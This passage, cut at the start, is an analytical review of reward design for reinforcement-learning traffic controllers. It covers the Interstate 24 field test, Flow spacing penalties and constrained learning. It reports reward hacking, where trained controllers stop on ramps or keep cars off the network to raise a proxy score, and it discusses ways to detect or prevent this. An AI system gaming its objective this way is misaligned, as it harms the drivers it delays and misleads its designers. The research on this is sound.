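| Free flow | Low-speed | −25.1% | +2.4% | −27.5% |
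| Free flow | High-speed | 0.0% | +1.6% | +0.3% |
| Free flow | Combined | 0.0% | +1.6% | +0.3% |

The original table labels its fuel column "fuel economy", but the percentages in it are reductions in fuel per mile. For example, it lists a rise from 36.85 to 49.39 miles per gallon as 25.39%. That is a 34% rise in fuel economy, or 25% less fuel per mile.

In the bottleneck and wave conditions, the low-speed policy saved fuel and raised throughput. Two other learned controllers cut fuel use by 12 to 13% in the wave condition but lowered throughput by a little over 1%. The trade-off therefore varies with the controller as well as the traffic. The comparison used very few recorded drives, so small differences in throughput deserve little weight.

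### Saving fuel by driving slowly

In free-flowing traffic, three learned controllers slowed traffic down, an unwanted behaviour that throughput did not reveal. Average speed fell from 71.9 miles per hour with no controlled cars to 52.1 under the low-speed policy and about 56 under the other two. All three cut fuel per mile by about 25%, but they also cut speed by 22 to 28%. A ten-mile trip would take 11.5 minutes under the low-speed policy instead of 8.3.

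Free-flowing traffic has few waves to remove, so most of this saving probably came from driving more slowly. Vinitsky's example of the midsize sedan showed that a fuel objective favours speeds well below those of an open highway. Throughput still rose by 2 to 3% because the slower vehicles travelled closer together. A designer who looked only at fuel and throughput would have seen an improvement in all three conditions.

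Several hand-designed controllers in the same comparison had the same problem as the learned ones. They slowed free-flowing traffic by 12 to 15% and cut fuel use per mile by 14 to 16%.

The designers avoided the slowdown by switching between two policies, a low-speed one below 60 miles per hour and a high-speed one above it. In free-flowing traffic, the combined controller gave the same results as the high-speed policy alone, so it saved no fuel but did not delay anyone. In the wave condition, it kept nearly all of the low-speed policy's fuel savings.

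The switch limits when the low-speed policy acts but does not change its learned behaviour. A car that slows to 50 miles per hour in a wave is still under the low-speed policy when the road ahead clears, and might not speed up enough for the controller to switch policies. Any such effect was small in the simulated wave, where the combined controller lowered average speed by only 2%.

### The cruise-control version

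The combined controller was version 5, which worked through the car's own adaptive cruise control. Earlier versions used direct acceleration commands, which only a few of the available vehicles supported, so the change allowed the designers to use nearly 100 cars. To support as many types of vehicle as possible, they also removed the distance to the vehicle ahead from the controller's observations. The controller could observe only whether a vehicle was within about 80 metres, along with its own recent driving, its current settings and information from the speed planner.

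Its reward at each step was

r = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v*)² − c₃Ē − c₄ × [h outside its limits]

Here v* is the planner's target speed, and a, v, Ē and h mean the same as in the acceleration controller's reward. Jang and colleagues do not give the values of the four coefficients.

The speed term squares the difference from the target speed, so driving 2 metres per second below the target incurs a penalty of 4c₂, while driving 10 below incurs 100c₂. A car can therefore open a gap with little penalty by driving slightly slower than the target.

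The term is only as good as the target speed. The planner used commercial traffic data that averaged speeds across all lanes over stretches of roughly 500 to 800 metres and arrived about three minutes late. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 3.6 kilometres in that time. Lichtlé and colleagues warn that driving at exactly the target speed would not guarantee smooth traffic or reasonable gaps.

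The cruise control offered three gap settings of about 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds, or 36, 45 and 60 metres at 30 metres per second. Each setting imposes a minimum gap but no maximum. If the controller sets a speed below that of the car ahead, the gap keeps growing whichever setting it has chosen.

The designers discouraged large gaps mainly through the speed term and the penalty for gaps outside the limits. But the controller could not observe the gap and had to infer it from its other information. The rule that kept the requested speed within 15 miles per hour of the car's recent average prevented abrupt changes but did not limit the gap either. The average falls as the car slows, so a series of requests could still bring the speed down to the minimum of 20 miles per hour.

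In a simulation of congested traffic on Interstate 24, this controller raised fuel economy by 9.1% when it drove 4% of the vehicles. The list of successive versions gives a 23% gain for the same controller. The larger figure seems to come from the wave condition with the second version of the speed planner, so a single percentage is hard to interpret without a description of the traffic.

### The field test of November 2022

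The field test ran from 14 to 18 November 2022. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), an overview of the experiment, describes a mixed fleet of 100 vehicles. The learned controller ran on Nissan Rogues with human drivers on board, and only in the westbound lanes, which carried morning traffic into Nashville.

The week's five mornings were not all comparable. On Monday, more than 80 Nissans used their factory cruise control. On Tuesday, bad weather kept the main fleet off the road. More than 80 cars ran the learned controller on Wednesday and Thursday, but the speed planner's server went offline for about ten minutes on Wednesday and responded slowly or not at all on Thursday. On Friday, 100 cars ran the controller and the engineers recorded no problems.

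A system of 276 cameras tracked traffic along 4.2 miles of the highway. It produced about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning, but most were fragments, with an average length of 18 seconds and 311 metres. The researchers estimated each vehicle's fuel consumption from its type, speed and acceleration, and the slope of the road. They did not measure the surrounding vehicles' actual fuel use.

Nobody could observe the same traffic without the controlled cars. Jang and colleagues say that comparing different days does not seem viable because traffic varies too much from day to day. They instead compared vehicles at different distances behind the nearest controlled car, using data from 7 to 9 a.m. on Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. Vehicles closer behind a controlled car had lower average speeds, less variation in speed and lower estimated fuel use.

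The fuel result is weak evidence of better fuel economy because it measures fuel per unit of time, as the training reward did. Suppose that vehicles close behind a controlled car average 18 metres per second and burn 1.4 millilitres per second, while those further back average 20 and burn 1.5. The closer vehicles burn less per second but more per kilometre, about 78 millilitres against 75. The article does not report total fuel divided by total distance for each group, which would show whether fuel economy improved.

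The evidence for smoother traffic is better. For Friday morning, the researchers measured how much speeds and accelerations varied among vehicles travelling below 23 metres per second, a cutoff chosen to exclude free-flowing traffic. They used the determinant of the covariance matrix, which gets larger as speeds and accelerations vary more. It was 10.23 for vehicles up to 300 metres behind a controlled car and 14.40 for those 300 to 600 metres behind, making it 29% lower for the closer group.

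Even this does not prove that the controlled cars caused the difference. A vehicle in dense traffic is more likely to have a controlled car a short distance ahead, so the two groups may already have been driving in different conditions. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary and say that further analysis could lead them to reconsider.

Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, report a separate experiment from the same week in which a single car with a hand-designed controller, driving in one of the four lanes, reduced oscillations in speed and differences in speed between vehicles. This supports the claim that a controlled car can smooth real highway traffic, and suggests that the benefit comes from the style of driving and does not require reinforcement learning.

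Descriptions of the test for wider audiences make stronger claims. Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency*, an announcement of the experiment, says one equipped car could influence up to 20 vehicles around it. *Teaching Cars to Drive* (2025), an overview of automated driving, says the team reported lower energy consumption for all drivers. The published comparison by distance does not establish a saving for all drivers, or how large any saving was. Jang and colleagues also report no field measurements of throughput or of the gaps the controlled cars kept, so their figures for the throughput lost to larger gaps come only from simulation.

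## Spacing rewards that punish only short gaps

The Interstate 24 reward penalised gaps that were too long or too short. Some other traffic rewards penalise only short gaps, including one from Flow, a framework for training controllers in simulated traffic. *Flow* (2017) describes how users can build their own road networks, including circular tracks, merges and highways that vehicles enter at a set rate, and train controllers to improve speed or fuel consumption across the whole network.

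The reward used with Flow has a speed term and a spacing term. The spacing term does not penalize gaps that are too long, so only the speed term can discourage them, and it does this well only in some kinds of traffic.

### The Flow reward

Cui, Macke and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion*, give a reward that amounts to

r = 1 − ‖V − v‖ ÷ ‖V‖ − α × Σ max(τ₀ − τᵢ, 0)

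V is the desired speed, repeated once for each vehicle on the network, and v lists the vehicles' actual speeds. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squares. The speed part is 1 when every vehicle drives at the desired speed and 0 when all are stationary. In the spacing part, τᵢ is the gap of controlled car i, τ₀ is a threshold and α is a weight.

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) measures the gap in seconds and uses a threshold of 1 second, a weight of 0.1 and a desired speed of 25 metres per second. With these values, a car half a second behind its leader loses 0.05 per step, and a car one or ten seconds behind loses nothing. *Mixed Traffic Control and Coordination from Pixels* (2023) also sets the threshold to 1, for a task in which vehicles merge onto a highway. The penalty there is meant to discourage bunching, which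 can start stop-and-go waves.

A threshold in seconds has little effect in slow traffic. At 5 metres per second, the penalty applies only when the car is within 5 metres of its leader.

### When the speed term closes a gap

The speed term depends only on a car's speed, so a car 20 metres behind its leader and a car 200 metres behind receive the same reward from it if they drive at the same speed. A long gap therefore reduces the reward only while it is opening. With a desired speed of 25 metres per second, a car that drops back by an extra 100 metres loses roughly the reward it would receive in four seconds at that speed, and it loses nothing more by keeping the gap.

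If the leader is driving below the desired speed, the speed term closes long gaps, because the car behind can recover the lost reward by driving faster until it catches up. But if the leader is at the desired speed, the car can catch up only by exceeding it, which the speed term penalises just as it penalises driving too slowly. A car that is 200 metres behind, perhaps because another vehicle has left the lane, then gets the most reward by keeping that gap.

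In dense traffic, where a car cannot reach the desired speed, it has only a weak incentive to catch up. A car following a leader that averages 5 metres per second covers 18 kilometres in an hour. If it drops back by 100 metres, it loses 0.6% of that distance, and the cars queuing behind it lose about the same. If the extra room absorbs enough stop-and-go waves to raise everyone's average speed by 1%, the long gap earns more reward.

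The squares in the formula weaken the incentive further when all the vehicles are far below the desired speed. Suppose one of 100 vehicles slows by 1 metre per second. The reward drops by 0.004 if they had all been driving at the desired 25 metres per second, but by only about 0.0004 if they had all been driving at 5 metres per second.

Road length also matters, as the length of the training runs did on Interstate 24. On the 700-metre merge network that Cui and colleagues describe, a car that drops back by 100 metres adds about a seventh to its time on the road, so the speed term discourages dropping back fairly strongly. A designer who saw sensible gaps on the short road could not assume that the same reward would produce them on the long one.

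No published Flow experiment seems to report cars that kept excessive gaps. This is weak evidence that none did, because the Flow benchmark's standard score is average speed, which does not reveal gaps. Controllers can also raise that score by keeping other vehicles off the road. *Dissipating stop-and-go waves in closed and open networks via deep reinforcement learning* (Kreidieh, Wu and Bayen) reports that controlling 10% of vehicles removed waves almost completely on a straight open road, and that even 2.5% made them rarer and smaller. Long gaps are one way to achieve this, so the result does not rule them out. Kreidieh's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Learning Methods for Mixed Autonomy Traffic* (2022), warns more generally that traffic's delayed feedback pushes designers into reward engineering, which "often results in undesirable learned responses".

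### Two other spacing terms

In *Dampen the Stop-and-Go Traffic with Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2020) also penalise only short gaps, but much more heavily. Their safety term is zero above a time gap of one second. Below that, it follows a quarter-circle curve down to −100 at contact, so the penalty is about 0.5 at 0.9 seconds, 13 at 0.5 seconds and 56 at 0.1 seconds.

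Korbmacher, Straub and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis and Simulation of Cooperative Buffer Strategies for Traffic Wave Mitigation*, use a two-sided term. It penalises any departure from a target distance:

−7.5 × |d − d*| ÷ d*, where d* = (1 second × speed) + ℓ

Here d is the distance to the vehicle ahead and ℓ is a minimum spacing. If ℓ is the 5-metre vehicle length and d is measured from front bumper to front bumper, the target is a time gap of one second. A separate safety term adds a small bonus for safe spacing and subtracts up to 50 as a collision approaches.

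The table shows what each spacing term subtracts at 10 metres per second, calculated from the formulas without that separate safety term. The three rewards use different scales, so for comparison the last column gives each reward's penalty for driving 1 metre per second too slowly.

| Reward | 5-metre gap (0.5 s) | 10-metre gap (1 s) | 100-metre gap (10 s) | Gap favoured by the spacing term | Driving 1 m/s slower |
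|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1 second or more | 0.04, if all vehicles slow |
| Jiang and colleagues | 13.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 second or more | 1 |
| Korbmacher and colleagues | 2.5 | 0 | 45 | exactly 1 second | 0.5 |

The two-sided term also avoids a loophole in the Interstate 24 reward, whose time-gap penalty vanished when the car almost stopped. The term's target distance shrinks as the car slows, so the penalty for a 100-metre gap rises from 45 at 10 metres per second to 150 at a standstill.

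### A 50-metre gap that no term asked for

Jiang and colleagues point out that a car could avoid both collisions and hard braking under their design by driving at a constant, very low speed, but the gap ahead of it would keep growing and it would become a moving bottleneck. They rely on a speed term to prevent this. The term equals the car's speed in metres per second, capped at the expected speed. Another term subtracts four times the square of the acceleration.

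In a simulated test, the trained controller drove the second vehicle in a line of ten on a single-lane road 70 kilometres long. The first vehicle replayed speeds that drones had recorded in congested traffic on German highways, and eight simulated human drivers followed the controlled car. The controlled car averaged about 50 metres behind the first vehicle, with a standard deviation of 30 metres. The recorded speeds were all below 18 metres per second, so 50 metres was a time gap of about 2.8 seconds or more, well above the one-second threshold.

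The weights explain why such a gap increases the total reward. Dropping back by 50 metres loses 50 units of speed reward, however long it takes. Accelerating or braking at 1 metre per second squared incurs a penalty of 4 units per second. A car that slows from 12 to 6 metres per second and speeds up again at that rate loses 48 units over 12 seconds. If a 50-metre reserve lets the car avoid this once, it makes up for almost all of the lost speed reward, and the car can rebuild the reserve between waves. With a smaller weight on acceleration, the same speed term would have favoured a shorter gap.

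The long gap did smooth traffic. The controlled car's speed varied 54% less than that of a human-driven car in the same position. The variation fell by 28% for the car immediately behind it and by 8 to 17% for the others. Fuel savings followed a similar pattern.

Jiang and colleagues also checked whether the controlled car had slowed everyone down, and found that its average journey speed matched a human driver's. That rules out a gap that grows without limit, but it is a weak test of whether the gap is too long, because even a 500-metre gap would reduce average speed over 70 kilometres by less than 1%. The simulation had no neighbouring lane from which other drivers could cut in, and no measure of how much road capacity the gap used. The 50-metre gap may have been a good choice, but the reward did not account for cut-ins or lost capacity.

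### A long gap despite a two-sided penalty

Korbmacher and colleagues placed 15 to 25 simulated cars on a 220-metre ring and trained a separate policy for each car, using the same reward for all of them. During training, randomly chosen cars braked hard for up to three seconds. In the arrangement that kept the highest average speed while withstanding these disturbances, one car settled at a much longer time gap than the rest, even though the reward penalised long gaps. The other cars drove close together behind it.

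The distance term on its own favours equal spacing. With 20 cars, the average distance from front to front is 11 metres, which is the target at 6 metres per second, so no car loses any reward if they are equally spaced. If 19 cars shorten their distance to 10 metres, the twentieth has 30 metres ahead of it. The 19 cars then lose about 0.7 each per step, and the twentieth loses about 13.

However, equal spacing is fragile, because one car's braking can start a wave, and waves reduce reward by slowing cars and causing near-collisions. The ring may also have kept the long gap open, because any space the other cars leave unused has to be in front of some car. If the car behind the gap speeds up and the others follow closely, the last of them speeds up too. That last car is the one ahead of the gap, so the gap stays open. Korbmacher and colleagues singled out this arrangement for its speed and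 robustness, but it may not have earned the highest return.

They then used a simplified model to work out why one long gap can help. In the model, traffic is stable against long waves only if the sum of the squares of the cars' time gaps is large enough. Traffic on the ring moves faster when the sum of the gaps themselves is smaller. Suppose there are ten cars, the squares must total at least 10, and no time gap may be below 0.6 seconds. If all ten cars keep a gap of one second, the gaps total 10 seconds. If nine keep 0.6 seconds and one keeps 2.6, the squares still total 10 but the gaps total only 8 seconds, so traffic can move 25% faster.

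This works only if the other cars close up. In simulations with standard driving models, lengthening one car's gap without shortening the others' eventually reduced the flow of traffic, and the loss grew with the gap. Even when the other cars do close up, one long gap may not be enough. In one model, a single car with nine times the normal time gap failed to stabilise the tightly packed cars behind it, while three cars with three times the normal gap succeeded. A penalty that treats every car alike cannot assign long gaps to some cars and short gaps to others, so a designer who wants this arrangement would have to reward the spacing of the whole group.

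### Writing the reward down

Gilbert and colleagues propose that designers keep a public record, called a Reward Report, of what a learning system optimises and why. The report lists the measures in the reward, other measures operators should watch, known failures and the people the system affects. A changelog records each revision and the observation that led to it. Knox and colleagues had recommended separating the true reward from the shaping reward. A Reward Report covers more than this, and designers keep updating it after the system goes into use.

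One of their examples applies the Flow reward to traffic at an exit from California's State Route 24 in Oakland. The deployment is hypothetical, and the changelog's dates, meetings and complaints are invented. In the story, engineers draft the report in October 2020 and put the controller on the road in January 2021. In February they find that it performs worse than in simulation, and they lengthen the simulated road from 500 to 800 metres. By April, officials notice that the controller holds up diesel vehicles, and they start monitoring diesel traffic. In June, residents complain that diesel vehicles are driving through their streets to avoid the exit, and the officials set up a task force.

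The story illustrates how a report might expose a side effect, but because it is fiction, it is not evidence that reports do so in practice. The known failures in the story do not include overlong gaps. The monitoring list includes throughput, which would fall if long gaps wasted scarce road space. It also includes vehicles per metre of road, and counts a lower number as an improvement. Long gaps would therefore count as an improvement on that measure even if they reduced throughput.

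The report also describes the reward loosely. Its plain-language summary for city officials lists "steady following distance" among the aims, but the formula penalises only short distances and would not penalise a gap that swings between 30 and 300 metres. The formula also omits the division by the desired speed that appears in the version from Cui and colleagues, so the speed term runs from 0 to 25 instead of 0 to 1, while the spacing weight remains 0.1. Two designers using the Flow reward with that weight could therefore train very different drivers. Under the report's formula, a half-second gap reduces the reward as much as a drop of 0.05 metres per second in the speed of traffic, compared with 1.25 metres per second under the other formula.

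### Setting a limit instead of a weight

Constrained reinforcement learning lets designers state a limit and leaves the training process to find the weight. If J is the expected return of a policy and C is the quantity to limit, such as the average time gap, the task is to maximise J while keeping C at or below a limit d. The usual method combines the two in a formula called a Lagrangian:

L = J − λ × (C − d), with λ ≥ 0

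The policy learns to maximize L, so λ acts as a penalty weight. Training also adjusts λ at intervals. It raises λ by an amount proportional to C − d when the policy exceeds the limit, and lowers λ, but never below zero, when the policy is within the limit. For a minimum throughput, C − d becomes the required throughput minus the actual throughput.

Suppose that an average time gap of g seconds saves 10g − g² per cent of fuel, and the limit is 3 seconds. With λ at 0, the best gap is 5 seconds, which exceeds the limit by 2. If training raises λ by the excess each time, λ rises to 2 and the best gap falls to 4 seconds. Then λ rises to 3 and the gap falls to 3.5, and the process settles at a λ of 4 and a gap of 3 seconds. From the final λ, designers can also see that relaxing the limit slightly would save fuel at a rate of 4 percentage points per extra second.

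Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, call limits like this one soft constraints and warn that policies can still violate them, especially early in training or in unfamiliar conditions. A limit on an average also permits a car to spend half its time at a 1-second gap and half at a 5-second gap. Hard constraints block forbidden actions, as the override rules on Interstate 24 did. Yan and colleagues cite a highway study in which building hard constraints into the learning rule worked better than reward shaping or a Lagrangian. Their own system uses a minimum safe distance, calculated from how hard each vehicle can brake, so its spacing constraint applies only to short gaps.

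Few published tests seem to apply constrained reinforcement learning to overlong gaps. The closest driving study with figures is a calculation by Korbmacher and colleagues, which involves no learning. They required traffic of 20 cars on a 201-metre ring to be stable, and lengthened all the time gaps by the smallest common factor that achieved this. In one driving model, when drivers responded slowly to differences in speed, giving one car a longer gap and shortening the others raised the highest stable flow by about 20% over equal gaps.

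The main difficulty is choosing the limit. In the earlier example with ten cars, the best arrangement had one time gap of 2.6 seconds and a total of 8 seconds. Even a limit of 2 seconds per car raises the smallest stable total to about 8.6 seconds and slows traffic by 7%. A limit of 1 second forces all the cars to keep equal gaps, which returns the total to 10 seconds. During training, the only clue that the limit was the problem would be a high λ.

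A limit that no policy can meet is worse. If designers require a throughput of 2,200 vehicles per hour from a road that can carry 1,900, the shortfall never disappears, and λ keeps rising until fuel economy has almost no influence on the policy. A throughput limit is also hard to learn from. Cui and colleagues note that rewards based on all the vehicles in a large network are noisy, because a controller has little influence over most of them. That noise and the slow response of traffic would also affect the measurements that training uses to adjust λ.

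## Cars that raise average speed by making others wait

The speed term in the Flow reward covers every vehicle on the network, so a controller can increase it either by improving traffic flow or by holding back a few cars so that the others go faster. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained controllers that learned to hold cars back. At a simulated highway merge, the controlled cars stopped on the on-ramp and stayed there.

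### Stopping on the ramp

Pan and colleagues built the task in the Flow simulator. Most of the traffic consists of simulated human drivers that follow the Intelligent Driver Model. The learned policy observes the position and speed of each car it controls and of the cars directly ahead and behind, and sets the controlled cars' acceleration. The true objective is a short average commute with little acceleration. One version of the proxy reward replaces commute time with the average speed of all vehicles.

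Policies with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, but policies with larger networks learned to stop on the ramp. The highway cars then no longer had to make room for merging cars, and because they greatly outnumbered the ramp cars, average speed rose even though the ramp cars remained stuck.

Stopping scores well when merging would slow the other cars enough to lower the average speed. Suppose 20 highway cars travel at 25 metres per second while two ramp cars stand still. The 22 cars average 22.7 metres per second. If the two cars merge and this slows everyone to 20 metres per second, the average falls to 20. In general, n cars travelling at speed V and m stopped cars average V × n ÷ (n + m). Merging earns more only if traffic then moves faster than that average, which in this example means slowing the highway cars by less than about 9%. The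 penalty on acceleration does not discourage stopping, because a stationary car avoids it, as it did under the fuel reward.

Measuring average commute time instead of average speed can reverse the ranking. Suppose each car has one kilometre to travel. If the ramp cars merge, all 22 cars take 50 seconds. If they stop, the 20 highway cars take 40 seconds, and each ramp car takes 40 seconds plus however long it waits. After a five-minute wait, the average commute is 67 seconds. It keeps rising without limit for as long as the ramp cars wait, whereas a stopped car can lower the average speed by only a limited amount because its speed cannot fall below zero.

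Rewarding a lower average commute time does not completely protect the ramp drivers. In the example, any wait shorter than 110 seconds still lowers the average, because 20 people each save 10 seconds.

### More capable agents and sudden shifts

The proxy used in the merge was one of nine that Pan and colleagues tested in four simulated tasks. The other tasks were setting social distancing rules during the COVID-19 pandemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and then measured the true reward to find out whether more capable agents would exploit a flawed proxy more.

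They measured capability mainly by the size of the neural network, which they varied by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. The true reward dropped in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it dropped suddenly at a certain size as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour, which they call a phase transition. Three of these four cases were in traffic.

| Flaw in the traffic proxy | Did the true reward drop? | Was the shift sudden? |
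|---|---|---|
| Penalty on acceleration too small | No | No |
| Penalty on lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Average speed used instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |

A sudden shift is hard to anticipate because smaller networks show little sign of it. A designer who tested only small networks would have seen the cars merge sensibly.

Pan and colleagues also varied capability in three other ways, each in a single task. In Riverraid, they trained agents for longer, and the true reward rose and then fell. In the pandemic task, they improved the agent's observations by testing more of the population for infection. The proxy reward showed no clear trend, while the true reward tended to fall slightly. In traffic, they made the agent's control more precise by rounding each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a smaller step. The proxy reward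 stayed about the same and the true reward fell.

The traffic results therefore support the claim about network size and, more weakly, the claim about precision. They provide no evidence about longer training or better observations, because the traffic experiments did not vary either.

The evidence on network size is also limited. For the average-speed proxy, Pan and colleagues published 23 policies. One of the researchers labelled seven of these problematic and the rest acceptable. That is a small sample for locating a threshold, because reinforcement learning can give different results from one training run to the next. It is also unclear why network size should matter, since even a tiny network can represent a policy as simple as braking until the car stops. The larger networks may have been easier to train and so more likely to find that policy.

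The average-speed proxy at the merge was also unusually poor. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of each policy, both early in training and at its best proxy score. The correlation was strongly positive in most cases, even where hacking occurred, and negative only for the merge proxy. Their most memorable example is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a strong agent optimises a proxy that usually agrees with the true objective, and their other cases are better evidence.

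Greater capability did not always cause harm. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive without shooting, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and scored higher on both rewards. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, which let them survive without doing anything.

Pan and colleagues then tried to detect bad policies automatically by measuring how differently an unknown policy and a trusted one acted in the same situations. For the average-speed proxy, detectors that averaged these differences over a run ranked a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one only 53 to 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector that used the range of the differences reached 71%. No detector worked well on every task.

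### Cars that never enter the simulation

If every waiting car counted, a growing queue would eventually lower the average speed so much that blocking the ramp no longer increased the reward. With 20 cars moving at 25 metres per second, five stopped cars bring the average down to 20 metres per second. In a simulator, though, the queue can grow only until the ramp is full. After that, new cars cannot enter the road network, and the average leaves them out.

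Cui and colleagues identified this flaw in the standard score of the Flow benchmark, which averages the speed of the vehicles on the network at each time step and then averages those figures over the run. This score works on a closed ring, where the same cars drive throughout. On an open road, a controlled car can slow down just after entering and keep others out until the cars ahead have room to drive at full speed. Pan and colleagues would call this a scope error, because the proxy measures the right thing in too small an area. Their example is a city that monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

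Cui and colleagues tested the flaw on a merge with a 700-metre highway and a 200-metre ramp. They set target inflows of 2,000 vehicles an hour on the highway, a tenth of them controlled, and 200 human-driven vehicles an hour on the ramp. They trained controllers with three rewards.

| Training reward | Average speed (m/s) | Vehicles entering per hour | Vehicles leaving per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
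| None (simulated human drivers) | 7.3 | 1,725 | 1,558 |
| Flow reward | 19.0 | 1,769 | 1,725 |
| Average speed | 19.3 | 1,408 | 1,379 |
| Outflow | 16.2 | 1,865 | 1,804 |

The average-speed reward produced the fastest traffic, at more than two and a half times the speed of human drivers, but 11% fewer vehicles got through. The simulator would have added about 610 vehicles in each 1,000-second run if the road had had room. Only about 390 entered under the average-speed controller, and the average speed did not include the about 220 vehicles that could not enter.

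The Flow reward also depends mainly on speed, yet training with it increased the number of vehicles getting through, so a flawed measure doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will exploit it.

### Counting the cars that leave

Cui and colleagues proposed replacing average speed with *outflow*, the number of vehicles that leave the network per hour. A controller cannot raise outflow for long by keeping cars out, because only cars that enter the network can leave it. When they trained a controller with outflow as the reward, 16% more vehicles got through than with human drivers. The average speed was lower than with the other two learned controllers but more than twice that with human drivers.

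Outflow counts all vehicles equally, so a controller that maximises it may sacrifice a few drivers. Suppose that 1,600 highway cars and 200 ramp cars get through each hour when the ramp is open, but 1,850 highway cars get through when a stopped car blocks the ramp. Blocking the ramp raises outflow from 1,800 to 1,850 cars an hour, although the ramp drivers never arrive. Cui and colleagues mention that a controller could instead minimise the longest delay of any vehicle, which would protect those drivers.

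Outflow is also an awkward reward when each car learns from its own experience, because much of a car's effect on outflow comes after it has left the network and stopped receiving rewards. Cui and colleagues therefore considered rewarding each car at every step for the average speed of all vehicles. With this reward alone, a controlled car learned to stop on the highway while merging cars passed at full speed. Only 271 vehicles an hour got through, 17% of the figure for human drivers, and traffic averaged 1.5 metres per second.

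The reward may explain this result, because a car collected it only while on the road. A car travelling at 20 metres per second crosses the 700 metres in 70 of the simulation's half-second steps. If the reward at each step is the average speed of traffic divided by a maximum of 30 metres per second, a car that crosses in traffic moving at 20 metres per second collects about 47 in total. A car that stays for all 2,000 steps collects about 100, even if traffic averages only 1.5 metres per second. With heavy discounting, the quick crossing would score higher, and the stopped car would instead mean that training had failed to find the better behaviour. Cui and colleagues describe the stopping as a local optimum.

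Giving each car a bonus of 20 for leaving the network fixed the problem and raised outflow to 1,745 vehicles an hour. A penalty for every step on the road worked about as well. The best version combined the bonus, a large time penalty and a small reward for average speed, and reached 1,797 vehicles an hour. In this network, a positive reward at every step had given cars a reason not to finish, whereas on Interstate 24 the designers had added a constant reward at every step to stop cars from ending their runs by crashing.

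Rewarding outflow did not always produce a good policy either. Cui and colleagues trained a single policy to control up to 30 cars at once on a simulated stretch of Interstate 696 in Michigan, more than eight kilometres long. With outflow as the reward, only 367 vehicles an hour got through, compared with 937 for human drivers. Driving like a human would have earned more than twice the reward, so the problem was in the training rather than the reward. Average speed was still 20% higher than with human drivers, so judged by average speed, the failed controller would have looked like an improvement. Using the policy trained on the short road, and applying it only near the junction, raised outflow to 1,017 vehicles an hour.

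### Counting the wait

*Cooperative Cruising* (Veksler, Hornstein and colleagues, 2024) points out that outflow depends on how long the simulation runs. If 1,000 cars arrive in the first half hour of a two-hour simulation, all of them may leave before the end whether the controller is good or bad. Outflow is then 500 vehicles an hour, even if the bad controller made everyone wait.

They returned to average speed but started each car's clock when it was due to enter the network:

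average speed of a car = distance driven ÷ (exit time − planned entry time)

If a car is still on the road when the simulation ends, the simulation's end time counts as its exit time. A car that waits 100 seconds at the entrance and then drives two kilometres in 100 seconds now has an average speed of 10 metres per second, not 20. Veksler and colleagues compare each car's speed with its speed in a simulation of human traffic, and average the percentage changes over all the cars.

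Counting every vehicle removes the benefit of hiding cars outside the network, but it does not rule out blocking traffic as a strategy, although they say it does. In the earlier example, the 20 highway cars speed up from 20 to 25 metres per second when the two ramp cars stop. Each highway car gains 25% and each ramp car loses 100%, so the average change is a gain of almost 14%. Blocking still improves the average because no car can lose more than 100% of its speed, however long it waits.

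The controller that Veksler and colleagues designed has less scope to exploit this. On a simulated two-kilometre section of Interstate 24, it sets the time gap that cars approaching a merge should keep, and their adaptive cruise control does the driving. The controller can only lengthen the gaps beyond their default. Large gaps ahead of a merge are intended in this design, to make room for merging cars and prevent hard braking.

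### Staying close to a reference policy

Better measures remove particular loopholes, but only after designers find them. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a remedy that does not require knowing where the proxy fails. It uses a *reference policy* (the paper's term is "base policy") whose behaviour is acceptable but not ideal. For traffic, this is a common model of human driving.

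Average speed seems a sensible proxy to a designer because, when people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy achieves a lower true reward than the reference policy.

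By this definition, average speed at the merge is a reasonable proxy that an agent can hack. Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation in the same kind of task, but they measured it on policies in training rather than on human-like driving. People hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so a correlation measured on human driving provides almost no information about cars that do.

The remedy is to penalise the agent for spending its time in situations that are rare under the reference policy. Training maximises

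J − λ × √χ², where λ = σ × √(1 − r²)

J is the policy's average reward under the proxy, and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures how differently the two policies divide their time:

χ² = average of (p ÷ q − 1)

For each situation and action, p is the share of time the learned policy spends taking that action in that situation, and q is the same share for the reference policy. Both shares give less weight to later steps. The average is weighted by p.

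Suppose driving consists of two situations, stopped on a ramp and everything else. The reference policy spends 1% of its time stopped on a ramp, and the correlation r is 0.6. A policy that spends 2% of its time stopped there has a χ² of about 0.01 and a penalty of 0.08σ. A policy that spends half its time stopped there has a χ² of about 24 and a penalty of 3.9σ, so stopping that much is worthwhile only if it raises the proxy reward by almost four standard deviations. A higher correlation makes the penalty smaller because the proxy is more trustworthy.

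Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy is larger than the penalty, its true reward is also higher. The proof does not cover policies that enter situations the reference policy never enters, and it does not show that training will find a policy with a large enough gain.

A more common method penalises differences between the actions that two policies choose in the same situation, but small differences can add up. A car that brakes only slightly harder than a human at every step may still end up stopped on the ramp. The new penalty applies to the time the car spends there.

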